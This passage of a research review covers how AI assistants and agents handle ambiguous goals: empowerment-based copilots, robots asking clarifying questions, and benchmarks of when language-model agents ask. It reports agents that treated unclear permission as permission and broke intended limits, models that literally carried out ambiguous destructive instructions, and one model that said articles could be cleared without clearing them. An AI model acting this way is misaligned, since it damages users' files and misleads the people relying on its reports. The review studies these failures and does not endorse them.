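They first compared it with goal guessing on a small grid. Four blocks surround a simulated person who is too weak to move them, and the assistant decides where to push the blocks. The possible goals conflict because a block pushed onto a goal square makes that goal unreachable.

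| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The failures occurred because the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stopped next to the block, and their behavior no longer gave the information that would have corrected the assistant's mistake. First-step loss does not measure the harm a wrong first step causes by preventing later correction.

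The user study used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, after 25 rounds of practice. Neither copilot could see the flags. One of them earned a bonus for states from which the lander could still reach many different positions, a measure that is easier to compute than true empowerment and stands in for it. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with that copilot and 17 percent with the other. They also agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a 7-point scale). They reported a greater sense of control with it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

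The better copilot mainly slowed and steadied the lander, which is a common improvement because it helps wherever the flags are. Whether to go left or right depends on the landing site, and the copilot mostly let the player decide, although some players felt that the extra stability reduced their sideways control. The other copilot sometimes swung the lander left while the player was steering right. So the study shows that preserving control works better than acting on a bad guess about the goal. It did not test a copilot with a good guess, and on the grid a good guess was faster than preserving control.

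### A robot that names what it is unsure of

A robot that learns from demonstrations can't tell whether people kept a cup at varying distances from a laptop because they didn't care about the distance or because they were concentrating on something else. The best route can differ from the start depending on which is true. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) checks for this ambiguity by looking for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then names those features in a sentence and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

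Researchers tested a robot's requests for more demonstrations with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each person taught the robot under three conditions. The robot either simply asked for more demonstrations, first carried out the movement it currently rated best, or said which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, as a share of the full range of possible scores.

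| Request | Change in reward score | Workload (0–100) | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 s |
| Robot shows its current movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 s |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 s |

Only the named feature led to an improvement, and it was small. In that condition, the learning method gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, because the robot had told people to attend to it. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about what the person was paying attention to.

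The researchers also chose the feature that the explanation named, so it was always the right one. The user study therefore tests how much a question about the right feature helps, and only the paper's simulations test whether the robot can find such a question.

Neither workload nor demonstration time differed significantly between conditions. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said that knowing exactly what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction, so a precise question can be more work for the person even when it is more useful to the robot.

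### What a question costs a busy person

The theory represents the burden of a question as a single number, c, and usually assumes that the person will answer. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, measured how often people do. In their online study, 140 people played an office worker who had to reach a series of rooms in time to fix computers. A lost robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Across 1,260 requests, people gave the right help 29.3 percent of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3 percent of the time, ignored the robot 45.3 percent of the time, and made mistakes the rest of the time.

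They fitted an equation to the probability of helping, with terms for the person, the time pressure, and how often the robot had recently asked. For an average person, it gives these figures:

| Time pressure | Robot asks at one meeting in five | Robot asks at every meeting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Barely time to help and finish the task | 24% | 11% |
| Barely time to finish the task | 7% | Under 1% |

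Helpfulness varied as much between people as it did between circumstances. With no time pressure, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 92 percent of the time, while someone one standard deviation less helpful than average would help only 8 percent of the time.

These rates can determine whether asking is worthwhile. In the earlier train example with an absent user, asking broke even when the chance of a reply was 1/7, or about 14 percent. By that standard, a robot that rarely asks would still gain from questioning someone with a little time to spare, but one that asks at every meeting would not, because its earlier requests have lowered the chance of a reply to 11 percent. A model that adds a fixed c for each question does not account for this drop.

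The people in this study were bystanders who had little to gain from the robot's success. Someone who has sent an assistant to buy a ticket for her would presumably answer more often.

A second experiment, with 100 people, tested whether a robot could use such a model to make better requests for help. The robot that considered both the person and the time pressure made about 7.8 requests per session, and people turned down 3.9 of them. A robot that considered only the circumstances made 9.6 requests and had 6.4 turned down, and one that considered only the person made 10.4 and had 6.9 turned down. The first robot asked less without getting less help. But its planner subtracted 0.2 points for each request and added 1 point for finding the room, and the researchers chose that penalty so that the robot would ask reasonably often. The study measured willingness to help, so it can't show how much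 task success a person would give up for one fewer interruption.

Another drawback of asking is that some questions are hard to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives the example of a self-driving car that must learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether someone prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but the question is useless because nobody can feel the difference. The answer would be close to random, and at h = 20 in the train example such an answer has no value. The paper's method therefore penalizes questions the person is likely to be unsure about. In user studies with a robot arm, people preferred the resulting system.

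A user may also be unable to answer a clear question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on agents that fix software, sets two requirements for a useful question. It has to concern information that improves the fix, and a typical person who reports a bug has to know the answer.

### Training a model to ask about breakfast

In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) built a test in which a language model prepares breakfast in a text-based kitchen. The test has 8 tasks, such as making an omelet, and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, of which 5 or 6 apply to a typical task. One user may want non-dairy milk, and another may want the cereal poured before the milk. The model isn't told these preferences, but it can ask about them, and a second language model answers as the user.

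The training method starts with a teacher model that has access to the user's preferences. Whenever the teacher would act differently from the student model, the student proposes a question that might have revealed why. If the question sufficiently raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's action, the student learns to ask it. Otherwise, the student usually learns the teacher's action. The results below are for users who did not appear in training.

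| Model | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reasons aloud before acting | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Training raised the share of preferences satisfied by 8.6 percentage points and added about seven questions per task. With roughly 5.5 relevant preferences per task, that is about 15 extra questions for each additional preference satisfied. Compared with the trained model, the model that always asks needs about 30 more questions for each additional preference, partly because it asks about things it could check for itself, such as whether the stove is on. Patel and colleagues didn't penalize questions in training. Few people would answer 15 questions to satisfy one more preference, such as getting the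 right milk, so the gain in preferences overstates the gain to a user.

In one comparison, training the student only on the teacher's actions, without the proposed questions, worked worse than never asking. The student asked roughly one question per task and satisfied 16.5 percent of preferences. The teacher had no need to ask, so the student learned to act as if it already knew the preferences.

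ADAPT also includes both first steps that suit almost every user and steps on which users' preferences conflict, and its overall score doesn't separate the two. For example, fetching a bowl suits almost everyone who wants cereal, but pouring in dairy milk doesn't.

### When an instruction has more than one reading

People often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person tells another what to build with blocks. When "the previous one" could mean either of two blocks, the human builders tended not to ask straight away. One builder acted on an unclear "the same thing" and then found that much of the work had to be mirrored. Language models in the same position sometimes asked, offering the two possible readings.

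Language models usually answer ambiguous factual questions without asking what the user meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role with different actresses in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models answered more than 95 percent of the time in most conditions and almost never refused. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Average accuracy was 46 percent on ambiguous questions and 54 percent on clear ones. Giving the models relevant passages raised accuracy to 55 and 67 percent, but they asked for clarification even less often.

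When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the same models could identify the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognize ambiguity without showing it. But many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of this apparent recognition is a general tendency to say yes. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

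*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that require action. The researchers rewrote each of 48 computer tasks to make the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's behavior ambiguous or missing. One rewrite replaced a request to count the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each ran in four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with tools and manage its input. The complete experiment had 20,160 runs.

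| Instruction | Finished the task | Stayed within limits | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column estimates the results with replies by substituting the same agent's average result under complete instructions for each run containing a question. For ambiguous goals, this recovers only 6.6 of the 51.5 points lost, so most of the loss comes from runs in which the agent never asked.

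When the limits were ambiguous, the agents finished almost as often as before, but fewer than half of the runs stayed within the intended limits. The agents often treated unclear permission as permission, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot treats a carpet as off limits until the user says otherwise.

How often agents asked depended heavily on their harness. Averaged over all the incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so testing a model in one harness may not predict how often it will ask in another.

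Nobody in these studies told a model to choose at random, but the agents' results varied between attempts at the same task. Across the six kinds of incomplete instruction, one DeepSeek model succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 39.9 percent of the tasks, and in all three on 11.0 percent. Some of this variation may come from the model interpreting the instruction differently on different runs, and some from ordinary mistakes. In either case, a user who gives the instruction once can't rely on getting the average result.

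### Middle answers and accidental caution

A model can sometimes avoid choosing between readings by covering several in one reply. Asked who played Annie, it could list all three actresses, a compromise action whose only drawback is length. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that such replies tend to be wordy and often don't state which reading each part answers. Some readings also contradict each other. Two readings of a database request may need tables with different structures, so no natural single reply serves both. A compromise can also be unavailable when an assistant has to act instead of answer. For example, it can't buy one ordinary train ticket to both York and Bath, even though it could describe the trains to each in one message.

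It is unclear how often models give replies that cover every reading. Su and Cardie sorted responses into answers, refusals and questions, so such a reply would count as an answer.

Models rarely decline to act, and they can do so for the wrong reason. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which an instruction contained a verb with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize". No model pointed out the ambiguity in any case. Some outcomes were harmless because the model happened to pick the less risky meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". In one case, the model said that some articles could be cleared but didn't clear them. In two others, models carried out an ambiguous destructive instruction literally. Because these five cases were selected failures, they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur, but they show why a harmless outcome is weak evidence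 that a model noticed the conflict.

### Missing details are easier to notice than rival readings

The clearest evidence that asking helps comes from instructions with missing details. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The figures below show the share of tasks with one deleted detail that each agent completed at least once in three attempts.

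| Model | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions and the Gemini models too few. Pu and colleagues distinguish this problem from true ambiguity, where each reading leads to a complete but different result. They also noticed that agents could do worse when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it was deleted. Agents may ask about a missing detail but tend to guess confidently at what a vague phrase means.

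Estimates from Huang and colleagues suggest the same pattern. Answering the agents' questions would have added 24.1 points when the goal was missing but only 6.6 when it was ambiguous. If the runs with questions would otherwise have failed, and their tasks were of average difficulty, agents asked in very roughly 32 percent of runs with a missing goal and 9 percent of runs with an ambiguous one. Agents therefore seem least likely to ask in the cases closest to a first-step conflict, where several interpretations each look complete.

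A wrong reading can also be hard to spot afterwards. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. They removed or blurred details that real researchers had left out of their first queries, such as a time period or a technical term. The reports then met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before, so checking only the citations would not reveal the problem. The agents often failed to detect that details were missing, and even when they did, they often continued without asking.

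*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompting a model to ask is not enough, because prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6 percent of vague instructions and, across vague and clear instructions together, decided correctly whether to ask 83.95 percent of the time. Methods that asked at similar rates could differ widely in this accuracy, so asking often doesn't by itself mean good judgment.

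### What the scores leave out

Simulated users make asking look more useful than it would be with busy people. The simulated user in Pu and colleagues' test replies whenever a question concerns the deleted detail, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 31.6 points from asking. If people answered only 29 percent of its questions, as the bystanders did for the lost robot, and unanswered questions left its score unchanged, the gain would be about 9 points. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking, but leave weighing them against the gain to later work.

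The scoring also makes guessing look better than it is when mistakes matter. Most of the agents worked in simulated or isolated environments, where a wrong action does no lasting damage. A score of 1 for success and 0 for everything else treats a wrong guess like no action, which corresponds to h = 0 in the train example. A guess then can't score worse than waiting, however unlikely it is to be right. Huang and colleagues record broken limits separately, but in their combined success score, an agent that opens a protected file gets the same 0 as one that stops to ask permission and gets no answer.

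Measuring the conflict would require a score for each action under every plausible reading, as in the columns of the train table. The tests of agents by Huang, Pu and Wen and their colleagues score the result only against the original instruction, so they can't show whether acting on the other reading would have mildly annoyed the user or deleted her only copy of a file.
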